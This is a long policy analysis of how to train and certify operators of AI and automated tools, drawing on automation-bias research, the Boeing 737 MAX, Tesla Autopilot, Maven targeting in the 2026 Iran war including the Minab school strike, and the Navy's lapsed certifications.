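In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Some saw the software fail during training, while the others only heard that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterward, though still not completely. This is one of the few experiments to compare two kinds of training, but the group was small and the experiment did not show whether the habit lasted.

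In 2000, Skitka and colleagues reported that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission in a flight simulation, but not errors of omission. Two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic. They concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Training that doesn't prevent these errors could still be worthwhile if it made them less common.

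Practice with failures can also make people too distrustful of a tool. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms were usually reliable. A trainer should therefore include many cases in which the tool is right, and tell the analyst afterwards which cases it got right.

Simulators are an obvious place for practice in catching a machine's errors. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, recommend realistic simulators for people who supervise crewless ships from shore. To be realistic, these simulators need to reproduce the ship's failures as well as its controls. If the simulated sensors always worked, a trainee could spend weeks learning to trust a system that is less reliable in fog or heavy seas.

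In a 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable automated system kept that level of trust when they used other systems. Training on a simulator that is easier than the real job could similarly leave an operator trusting the tool too much. To check, a trainer could compare how often each operator questions the tool in the simulator and at work.

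### What tests of AI literacy measure

A small US Navy programme provides some direct evidence on whether a general test of AI knowledge is a good way to choose operators. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) studied two groups of 13 trainees who learned to operate and maintain robots. The six-week course included six units on AI, which covered topics such as how to recognise when a system has failed.

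The trainees did better on quizzes about each unit after studying it. But their scores did not improve significantly on a published test of general AI literacy or on a version that Bogart and colleagues had revised. Some of the published questions were out of date, including one that assumed people could identify an AI by using irony because the AI would not understand it.

Bogart and colleagues also wrote a test based on situations at work. In one question, engineers' reports on failed landing gear are too vague to train a model properly, and the trainee must work out how this would affect the model's predictions. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with performance on two of three practical tasks than scores on the revised literacy test did. The correlation with a written exercise about the trainees' decisions was 0.70, compared with 0.24 for the literacy test.

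These figures are very uncertain because only ten people had complete results. With so few people, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.92. The practical tasks also involved collecting and labelling images rather than catching wrong advice, and the course left out its unit on decision support. The result is a reason to prefer realistic questions, but it does not show that either test would identify a good targeting analyst.

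### Tesla drivers, who need no certificate

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Drivers need only an ordinary licence to use it, with no further test, and they often learn about new features from notes that come with a software update.

In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried Autopilot and wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that he knew this was "not a recommended use". Weeks later a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

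The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, later examined nearly 1,000 crashes. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. It also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on automatic steering, and could suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It included no training or examination. Drivers could skip the written summary and easily ignore the instructions. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation of both the steering feature and the update. When Kahn and colleagues wrote that November, it was not yet clear how well the changes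 had worked.

These crashes do not show that an examination would have saved lives, because there was no group of tested drivers for comparison. McNeill's email suggests that a written test would have done little for him, since he already knew the rule he was breaking. Suspending inattentive drivers is closer to certification, because drivers who perform poorly can lose the right to use the system. Suspension also depends on how they behave on an ordinary day rather than on the day of a test.

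Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, want militaries to monitor AI operators and teach them that people take more risks with technology they think is safe. Citing road safety research, they argue that people correct for this tendency once they know about it. That may be true of some drivers, but the paper cites no trial of such lessons with AI operators.

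### Which training has evidence behind it

An employer with a week to prepare new operators should spend most of it on the job itself and on practice with the tool's mistakes. The mammography experiment is the best evidence for teaching job skills, although one week cannot replace years of experience. The 2008 experiment is the best evidence for practice with failures, because its comparison group received only a warning. A lecture on automation bias takes little time and may reduce errors of commission. General lessons on AI have the weakest support, and the nine-country survey gives some reason to fear that a very short lesson could increase reliance.

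A five-day course for an analyst, which nobody has yet tested, could include two days identifying vehicles in unlabelled video and two days working with the real tool, with an instructor telling her after each batch which errors she had missed. The batches should include vehicles that the tool failed to mark, since warnings do not seem to help people catch those errors. On the last day, she could learn the tool's known limits and practise finding evidence that it did not supply.

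Certification could be useful even if training achieved very little, because some radiologists coped with wrong suggestions much better than others. A hospital could use a test to decide who should work with the tool unsupervised. That would work only if the people who catch errors in a test also catch them in later work. Selecting people this way would also leave fewer of them to use the tool, and if even the best readers missed half of the errors, the hospital would still need a better tool.

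## Whether a certificate can keep up with changing software

An examination measures how well an operator works with one version of a tool. When the supplier changes the tool, the operator's commander has to decide whether the result still counts. Airlines have faced this problem for decades and usually handle it well. But in 2018 and 2019, two crews with valid certificates crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose of the plane down. Their training had not covered that software.

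### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to burn less fuel than its predecessor, the 737 NG. The new engines were larger, so engineers mounted them higher and further forward. In some extreme manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than federal rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

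In its review, the FAA (2020) explains how one faulty sensor could make this dangerous. The MAX has two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch, but five seconds after he released it, MCAS pushed again. Unless he fully reversed each push, the pushes added up until he could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

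Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the 737 NG to the 737 MAX without simulator training. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this was central to Boeing's sales strategy. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots could not fly the two versions interchangeably.

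The aim also affected what Boeing told pilots. In June 2013 an employee warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact", and his team planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The agency later approved level B differences training, which requires only a lecture or computer lesson, and estimated that the training would take about two hours.

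Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers that the system was new. An international panel of regulators found that the information had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, so staff had trouble understanding what MCAS could do.

CBS News reports that Boeing also assumed pilots would respond to correct a mistaken push within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share that result with the FAA or the airlines.

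On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, which caused MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, to push the nose down more than 20 times. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told that crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. Their captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

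The FAA then ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure, in a directive that did not mention MCAS. On 10 March 2019 MCAS pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 four times, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators reported that this crew had also cut the power, but could not turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser, and apparently switched the power back on. Both captains had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,000 hours.

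The MAX pilots' manual also described an alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional extra display, which more than 80 per cent of the fleet lacked. Boeing employees had known about the mistake before the first crash, but the company had not told airlines.

The FAA grounded the MAX until November 2020 and required a redesign in which safety does not depend on how fast the crew reacts. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once per event and always leaves the pilots enough control to fly the aircraft.

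Pilots also had to retrain, and the FAA tied the training to a specific software version. *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), an FAA notice to its inspectors, required airline pilots who had qualified with the old flight-control software to take ground lessons and simulator sessions before flying with version P12.1.2. Training centres had to install the same version in their simulators and check that the manual wheel was as hard to turn as in the aircraft.

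Simulator training before 2018 would have prepared pilots for MCAS wrongly pushing the nose down only if instructors had included that failure, and the pilots' manual did not describe the system. The survival of one Lion Air crew is evidence that the right knowledge could save an aircraft. But the Ethiopian crew crashed even though the FAA had already issued its revised procedure, which supports the FAA's decision to change the software as well as the training.

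### Where AI tools differ from aircraft

Passengers first flew on planes with MCAS about five years after Boeing began designing it. Military AI models are supposed to change much faster. Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy says the Department of War cannot work with models that are "months or years old". After the crashes, the FAA spent more than 60,000 staff hours reviewing the MAX. Doing that much work in 30 days would take 250 people working eight hours every day. Most updates need far less review, but a regulator that gets a new model every few months cannot study each one that closely.

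Users may not notice when a model changes. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, although the product kept its name. Other researchers thought the model's behaviour had changed but it had not lost an ability. Either way, a user who relied on the old behaviour would have been misled. Wood wants handlers to be involved in a model's training, and they would have to get to know each replacement too.

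An AI model's faults are also harder to list. Engineers could have worked out what a false sensor reading would do to MCAS, because they had written the rules it followed. An image-recognition model learns its own rules from examples, and each retraining can change them. If retraining cuts a tool's errors from 500 to 400 in 10,000 recommendations, but 250 of the 400 are new, an operator who had learned all the old errors would recognise only the other 150.

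In 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that standard retraining methods introduced new errors in models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They also showed that a more accurate update could make a person and a model perform worse as a team, because the person still trusted the model in cases it had begun to get wrong.

A tool's behaviour can change even when the supplier has not updated it. Snow or new camouflage can make a vehicle detector less accurate. A language model can respond differently to small changes in wording, so an officer who asks which vehicles "might be" rocket launchers may get a longer list than one who asks which "are". A certificate tied to a version number would stay valid in these cases, even though the operator's test may not have covered snow or the new wording.

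A single certificate is also hard to design for a general-purpose tool. A pilot's type rating covers a fairly stable set of tasks, whereas the Pentagon's GenAI.mil gives the same models to people who translate leaflets, summarise intelligence and write software. The earlier test with 59 errors takes about a week, so separate tests for ten uses would take each person about ten weeks. A military would have to choose the few uses that are dangerous enough to justify a test.

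All of a tool's users can also receive the same fault at once. This was partly true of the MAX, since the whole fleet had the same version of MCAS, but a crash also required a faulty sensor. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although it withdrew the update after 78 minutes. A simultaneous update may also cause everyone's certificate to lapse on the same day, leaving nobody with a current one to supervise the others.

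### What software makes easier

Software also allows safeguards that would be impossible or very expensive with aircraft. For example, a military can run a new model in what engineers call shadow mode, where the model processes current drone video but analysts see only the old model's output. An airline cannot try out a new aircraft on its passengers without putting them at risk.

Shadow mode can show what has changed. If the two versions label 10,000 vehicles and differ on 300, specialists can review those 300 instead of all 10,000. Within days, they could list the main differences, and examiners could use the list to write a short test. The method misses errors that both versions make. Because operators do not see the new output, the method also cannot show whether they would believe it.

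The next step is to release the new version to a few people. If 1,000 analysts each review 240 recommendations a day, and an update adds one dangerous error per 1,000 recommendations, a full release would produce 240 extra errors a day, while a release to 20 analysts would produce about five. Those 20 could be experienced analysts who work in pairs and know that the version is new.

Software can also log everything it recommends. If an analyst reports that a targeting tool has mistaken a bus for a launcher, engineers can search the logs the same day for similar images and see who else accepted the label. By contrast, regulators linked the two MAX crashes only after comparing satellite tracking data, the first aircraft's flight recorder and wreckage from the second.

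Finally, an AI supplier can often restore the previous version of its software within hours. Boeing could not just switch MCAS off, because the MAX would then have broken federal rules on how the controls must feel. If a team goes back to last week's targeting model, its operators' certificates are current again, because they passed their test on that version.

These safeguards weaken the case for long testing before any use if someone notices errors quickly and can undo the harm. A supply tool often meets both conditions. If it sends too much fuel to a base, a clerk will probably notice the surplus and can redirect it. A mistaken strike usually meets neither, because nobody can reverse it and the unit may never learn that it hit the wrong vehicle. CrowdStrike withdrew its update quickly, but still too late for many customers, whose technicians had to repair the crashed computers by hand.

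Going back to an earlier version also depends on having access to it. A unit at the front may have lost its connection, or the supplier may have shut down the old model. A military that counts on being able to go back should keep a working copy of the previous version and practise the switch.

### How long a certificate stays current

If a new version replaces the old one every *T* days and operators need *L* days to requalify after each change, they hold a current certificate for (*T* − *L*)/*T* of the time. With a new version every 90 days and 30 days to requalify, that is 67 per cent of the time. With a new version every 30 days, they would never hold a current certificate, because the next version would arrive on the day they qualified.

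| Time between versions | 30 days to requalify | 7 days to requalify | 1 day to requalify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 92% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 180 days | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 90 days | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 30 days | 0% | 77% | 97% |

The Pentagon's January strategy may not go as far as making the bottom row official policy. In it, Hegseth tells the Department of War's AI office to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed" within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* puts this more strongly, reporting that the latest models "must be deployed" in that time.

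The 30 days are also the delay between a model's release and its deployment, not the time between models. If a supplier releases a model every 90 days and the Pentagon deploys each one 30 days later, operators still get a new model every 90 days. An operator who uses models from three such suppliers could get a new one every 30 days on average. If each took her 30 days to learn, she would always be requalifying.

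Operators could use the delay to prepare. If versions are 90 days apart and requalifying takes 30 days, ten days of early access would raise the share of time a certificate is current from 67 to 78 per cent, and 30 days would raise it to 100 per cent. But testers and examiners would need much of that time first. A commander could instead keep the old version running until enough operators had passed, which would keep their certificates current but delay the benefits of the update.

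Units will often need longer than individuals to recertify after an update. If 50 analysts need a week each and only ten can leave their posts at a time, the last ten will finish 35 days after the update. With a new version every 90 days, the first ten would hold a current certificate 92 per cent of the time and the last ten 61 per cent. Each analyst would spend about four weeks a year on tests.

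The formula is a strong argument against full requalification after every update, but a weak one against certification in general. Under the formula, an operator becomes unqualified on the day of an update, even though most of her skill probably still applies. Many updates also change very little. If a new version arrived every 30 days and requalifying took 30 days, operators who had to requalify fully after every update would never be current, but they would be current 75 per cent of the time if only one update in four required it.

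### Freezing a version

A military could also slow the changes down by keeping one version of a targeting tool for a year, accepting only urgent security fixes, and examining its operators once. If they needed 30 days to qualify, they would be certified on the version in use for 92 per cent of the year.

A year-long freeze delays improvements, so it may let through more errors than it prevents. Suppose that, as in the earlier examples, certified operators miss 25 of the frozen version's 500 errors. A new version makes only 300 errors in the same number of recommendations. Operators who have not requalified could miss up to 8 per cent of those and still let fewer than 25 through. In that case the military should install the update, even though nobody's certificate would be current. A freeze makes more sense when the new version is only slightly better or fails in very different ways.

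Freezing the software only for the length of a deployment would keep updates from surprising operators in combat and would cost less than a longer freeze. The military would still need a contract that lets it keep the old version, which may be hard to get if it buys AI as a continuing service. Snow or new camouflage could still make the frozen tool less accurate, so someone would have to keep checking its results.

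### How aviation regulators treat learning systems

Aviation regulators are moving towards something close to a freeze on changes to AI systems in use. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguished "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing as people use them, and planned to start with the learned ones. A learned system can still get updates, but an authority can review each one as a separate change.

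The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to fit aviation's rules to the EU's AI Act. It published them on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) and gave the public three months to comment (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025).

EASA's regulatory proposal covers AI that assists a person or works with one as a team. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal applies to models trained with or without labelled examples and addresses human factors as well as the software.

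In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA says a supplier should provide evidence that its system works safely within a "declared operational domain", meaning the conditions for which the supplier says it is suitable. The supplier should also monitor performance and practise configuration control, which means recording exactly which version is in use and managing every change. Configuration control would reveal that a supplier had replaced a model, while monitoring could reveal that an unchanged model had begun to fail because conditions had changed.

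These requirements mainly concern system certification. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular branches of aviation. An EASA document on the rulemaking lists the regulations on aircrew and on air traffic controller licensing as related rules, so requirements for operators may follow. For now, the MAX notice is a clearer model than the AI proposals for tying a person's training to a software version.

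### Retesting after a measured change

When a software freeze ends, someone has to decide how much retraining the new version requires. Examiners could run the old and new versions on a fixed set of images whose contents they know. If the results hardly differ, operators would read a short notice. If the new version fails on a type of vehicle that the old one recognised, operators would practise on that type and take a short test. If it fails in many new ways, they would requalify in full.

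An average score is not enough for this decision, because a new version might do better in deserts and worse in towns with no change in overall accuracy. Examiners would need results for each important type of target and condition, and that takes many images. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a tool's miss rate for rocket launchers had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, they would need about 435 pictures of launchers for each version. They would usually need fewer if both versions were tested on the same pictures, but armies may not have even that many pictures of an enemy's rarest equipment.

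They should also compare the new version with the one on which the operator last passed, rather than with the previous version. If the rule required retraining when 5 per cent of labels changed between consecutive versions, ten updates that each changed 2 per cent would never trigger it, although together they could change up to 20 per cent.

Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS on the MAX as a small change, and an AI supplier whose customers dislike retraining would have a similar reason to play down an update. An independent examiner should therefore choose the test cases and set the thresholds before the comparison is made. The examiner also has to include the right failures. A comparison of the NG and the MAX with working sensors would not have revealed the danger, but one with a faulty sensor probably would have.

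The US Food and Drug Administration already agrees on some tests of medical devices in advance. Under guidance it completed in 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make to an AI device and how it will test them. If the agency agrees to the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A military could ask for a similar plan and specify which test results would require operators to retrain.

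Engineers can also make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues retrained models with a penalty for new errors, so that an update was less likely to fail where the old version had succeeded. A strong penalty can make the model somewhat less accurate, but that may be worthwhile if operators have only a day to learn the new version.

### Certifying people for a task

An analyst could instead earn a certificate for a task, such as identifying vehicles in drone video, with whichever tool her unit uses. The certificate would stay valid through most updates, because the exam would mainly test her skill at the task. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists coped best with wrong suggestions, which is some evidence that such skill protects people from a tool's errors. A task certificate would also suit general-purpose tools. Someone who uses a language model to summarise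 intelligence could take a test on that, while a colleague who uses it for routine letters would not need one.

A task certificate would not cover how a particular version of the software behaves. Both crews in the 737 MAX crashes were qualified to fly a 737, but they also needed to know how one piece of software behaved when a sensor failed. Differences training, which teaches pilots what has changed between aircraft variants, is meant to fill that gap. A targeting analyst could similarly hold a task certificate for a year or two, and take a short lesson and test on each new version of her tool.

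If the lesson and test took one day, an analyst's certificate would be current 97 per cent of the time, even with a new software version every month. But a realistic test of that length would contain only about 12 errors for her to catch. If she caught them all, the examiner could be 95 per cent confident only that she misses fewer than about 22 per cent of errors.

The examiner could learn more about the update by filling the test day with cases on which the old and new versions disagree. Like any test full of difficult cases, this one would not predict how often the analyst misses errors at work. It would show whether she understood the changes that engineers had found, but she could still be unprepared for any they had missed.

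## What delay costs, and whether certification survives operational pressure

A military that delays using an AI tool until its operators pass an examination loses whatever the tool would have achieved in the meantime, but expects fewer mistakes once the tool is in use. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts, how long the military then uses the tool and how many mistakes certification prevents. It also depends on whether commanders still require certification when they are busy.

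### When waiting pays

Suppose a tool brings a benefit of *b* a month, and its operators' mistakes do harm of *h*₀ a month if they are uncertified and *h*₁ if they are certified. A delay of *D* months costs *D*(*b* − *h*₀), which is the benefit the military gives up minus the harm it avoids by not using the tool. Over the next *M* months, certification saves *M*(*h*₀ − *h*₁). Waiting therefore pays when

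*M*(*h*₀ − *h*₁) > *D*(*b* − *h*₀).

With invented values of 10 for *b*, 4 for *h*₀, 1 for *h*₁ and six months for *D*, the delay forgoes a net benefit of 6 × 6 = 36. Certification then adds 3 a month to the net benefit, so waiting gives a greater total benefit only after more than 12 months of use, or 18 months after the decision. In a nine-month war that starts on the day of the decision, fielding the tool at once brings a net benefit of 54, while waiting leaves three months of use and a net benefit of 27.

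| Change to the invented example | Months of later use before waiting pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 12 |
| The delay lasts one month | 2 |
| Certification cuts monthly harm only from 4 to 3 | 36 |
| Uncertified operators learn in use, and their monthly harm falls to 2 after six months | 36 |
| Uncertified operators learn in use, and their monthly harm falls to 1 after six months | Waiting never pays |
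| Uncertified operators do harm of 10 a month | Waiting pays from the start |

If operators can learn a tool by using it, there may be no reason to delay its use until they are certified. This holds only if they find out about their mistakes, and targeting analysts often do not.

A six-month delay in releasing a targeting tool does little harm in peacetime, when the tool is of little use, but could do great harm at the start of a war. A military can avoid most of that harm by examining its staff before it needs them. It can also release the tool for low-risk work while staff prepare for the exam.

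The formula requires benefits and harms in the same unit, so someone has to decide how to weigh soldiers' lives against those of foreign civilians. It also uses averages, which can hide rare disasters. If certification removes a 1 per cent monthly chance of a disaster that does 300 units of harm, it prevents 3 units of harm a month on average. Yet a military without certification would have a 79 per cent chance of going two years without such a disaster, and might conclude that it had never needed the examination.

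### The gains claimed in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

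According to the same statement, the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. The two figures may describe different steps, such as writing a strike message and coordinating a day's attacks. Stanley gives no error rate for either and does not estimate how many targets the military could have struck without the software.

Some of the benefit is easy to believe. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told the military news site Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Software that helps people review more of it could reveal a hidden missile launcher or a school beside one.

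A strike is a means to an end. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and disrupting shipping almost nine months into the war. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

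In the formula, *b* would then fall during the war, because finding targets faster is worth less when few remain. A delay in the fifth month would therefore do less harm than one in the first, which would have taken away the most useful months, when surprise still helped.

Evidence from earlier wars does not show whether Maven reduces harm to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces began using its image recognition in December 2017. But the number of strikes Maven supported is still classified, and the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, so a rise in civilian harm could have come from the new rules.

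Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor said he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was right, the software found a real vehicle and people misjudged who was inside.

Nobody can fill in *h*₀ and *h*₁ without checking the results of strikes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse unless it checks those results.

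### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) reports that at least 157 people died, most of them children. KEYT reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017, walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. But the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. Within two weeks, officials told The Intercept (2026) that the military's preliminary inquiry had found a "targeting error" based on old coordinates.

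NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the fullest account of AI's part, a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials. Some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The site was then entered into Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

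Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to these officials, though it remains unclear why. Palantir, which makes the system, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Other reporting places more of the blame on people. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials blamed out-of-date data that people had supplied to Maven. Both accounts can be true, since one group may have left a wrong entry in the database while another trusted the software to catch it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officers had also bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

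The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose to attack a school. The reporting also does not establish how much the over-reliance on Maven contributed. Staff working entirely by hand from the same database might have made the same mistake, though perhaps with more time to notice it.

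An official report could answer some of these questions, but the Pentagon had not released one by 26 November. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that officials had regarded the work as nearly complete for months, and that both defence bills in Congress contain provisions meant to force the report's release. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though its finding is not binding.

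If the officials' account is right, some operators made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning to mean the intelligence was sound. An examiner could have exposed that belief by giving an operator a target with a ten-year-old database entry and seeing whether she asked for a recent photograph.

Passing such a test would not have connected the two databases or given her time to look. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, and no rule required a review. Palantir has since reportedly added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Thorough certification of the system might have revealed the need for this function before the war.

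Rechecking the targets need not have taken long. If each site took half an hour, ten analysts working ten hours a day could have rechecked 1,000 sites in five days. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from rushing in combat, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The United States set the date of this war, so it could have examined its operators and rechecked its targets first.

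### How well operators were prepared

The Army was still organising its Maven training when the war began. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, a US Army article, describes a week of lessons for future instructors that ended on 27 February, the day before the first strikes. Senior instructors were still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators. Mike Clowser, who led the training plan, said the Army had to deliver training quickly because Maven was "being fielded so fast".

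In June 2026, instructors trained 12 soldiers on Maven from a reserve unit that was about to deploy. The commander said the unit needed accelerated training because it had lacked immediate access to the system (DVIDS, *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions*).

Neither article describes the officers who prepared the strike on Minab. The officers may have had other training, or years of practice with Maven. The articles show that part of the Army was building its basic course after the software had become central to American targeting.

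The gap looks even larger for general-purpose AI. Stanley told Congress in May that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and had delivered training to more than 30,000 people, about 2.5 per cent of that number. Most of those users probably do office work, where mistakes are easier to correct. The figures also leave out any training the services provided themselves.

Task & Purpose reports that all active-duty and reserve Marines must complete a one-time online course on the basics of AI, which takes about 45 minutes, by 31 December. A spokesman said the course emphasises "AI awareness and practical application rather than technical expertise".

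A completion record shows that a Marine has finished the course, but not that she can use Maven or any other particular tool, would notice a wrong recommendation, or will still be skilled two years and several software versions later. The course is therefore not operator certification, and the Marine Corps does not present it as such.

A 45-minute course may still be worthwhile to warn people not to paste secrets into a public chatbot. But for roughly 200,000 Marines, it takes about 150,000 hours in total, enough for 3,750 analysts to take the week-long test with 59 errors. Commanders should not assume that the course reduces automation bias, because a little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more.

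The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives that cannot advance bills, heard some of these concerns on 16 September 2026 at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. The person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

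Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, called for specialised training. That would help with the ability Mysyshyn described, which an examination could measure. But the information and time an operator gets depend on her commander and the tool's designers. An operator who caught every error in a test at two minutes per target might catch far fewer if her commander allowed her 20 seconds, so a certificate should state how much time she had per target in the test.

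### Certificates that lapse

The US Navy's experience shows what can happen to a certification scheme when ships are busy. On 21 August 2017, near Singapore, the captain of the destroyer *John S. McCain* saw that his helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, so he ordered the crew to move the speed controls to a second console. They accidentally moved the steering there as well, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. When the crew tried to slow the ship, only one propeller slowed at first, which helped turn the destroyer into the path of a tanker. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

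Several of the sailors on watch had come on loan from the cruiser *Antietam*. Navy investigators found that the *Antietam*'s steering controls differed significantly from the *McCain*'s and that the sailors had too little training to make up for the difference. Even the senior officer responsible for the training standards did not properly understand how to transfer steering between consoles. When sailors sign off on each other's skills, a gap in an assessor's knowledge can pass to everyone she approves.

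Differences training might have prevented the confusion, but a short-handed ship would be tempted to skip it. A targeting staff that borrows analysts during a war would be tempted to skip it too, especially if the analysts had passed a test on an older version of the staff's software.

The problem went well beyond one ship. GAO, the congressional audit office, told Congress in September 2017 that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June. More than two-thirds of these had been out of date for at least five months. The expired share had grown more than fivefold since GAO's report of May 2015. The ships spent so much time on operations that they had no dedicated training periods.

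These figures show that commanders will keep sending crews to sea after their certificates run out. A cancelled patrol is an immediate and visible loss, while a crew's declining skill may not show for months. The figures do not prove that expired certificates caused the *McCain* collision or the other fatal one that summer, because many ships with expired certificates did not collide, and a certificate in air warfare has little to do with steering.

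Lapsed certificates also weaken the case for waiting. If 37 per cent of an AI tool's use happens under expired certificates, and operators with expired certificates do as much harm as uncertified ones, certification in the invented example would save about 1.9 a month instead of 3. It would then take about 19 months to make up for the six-month delay. The assumption about harm is pessimistic, because people do not lose all their skill on the day a certificate expires.

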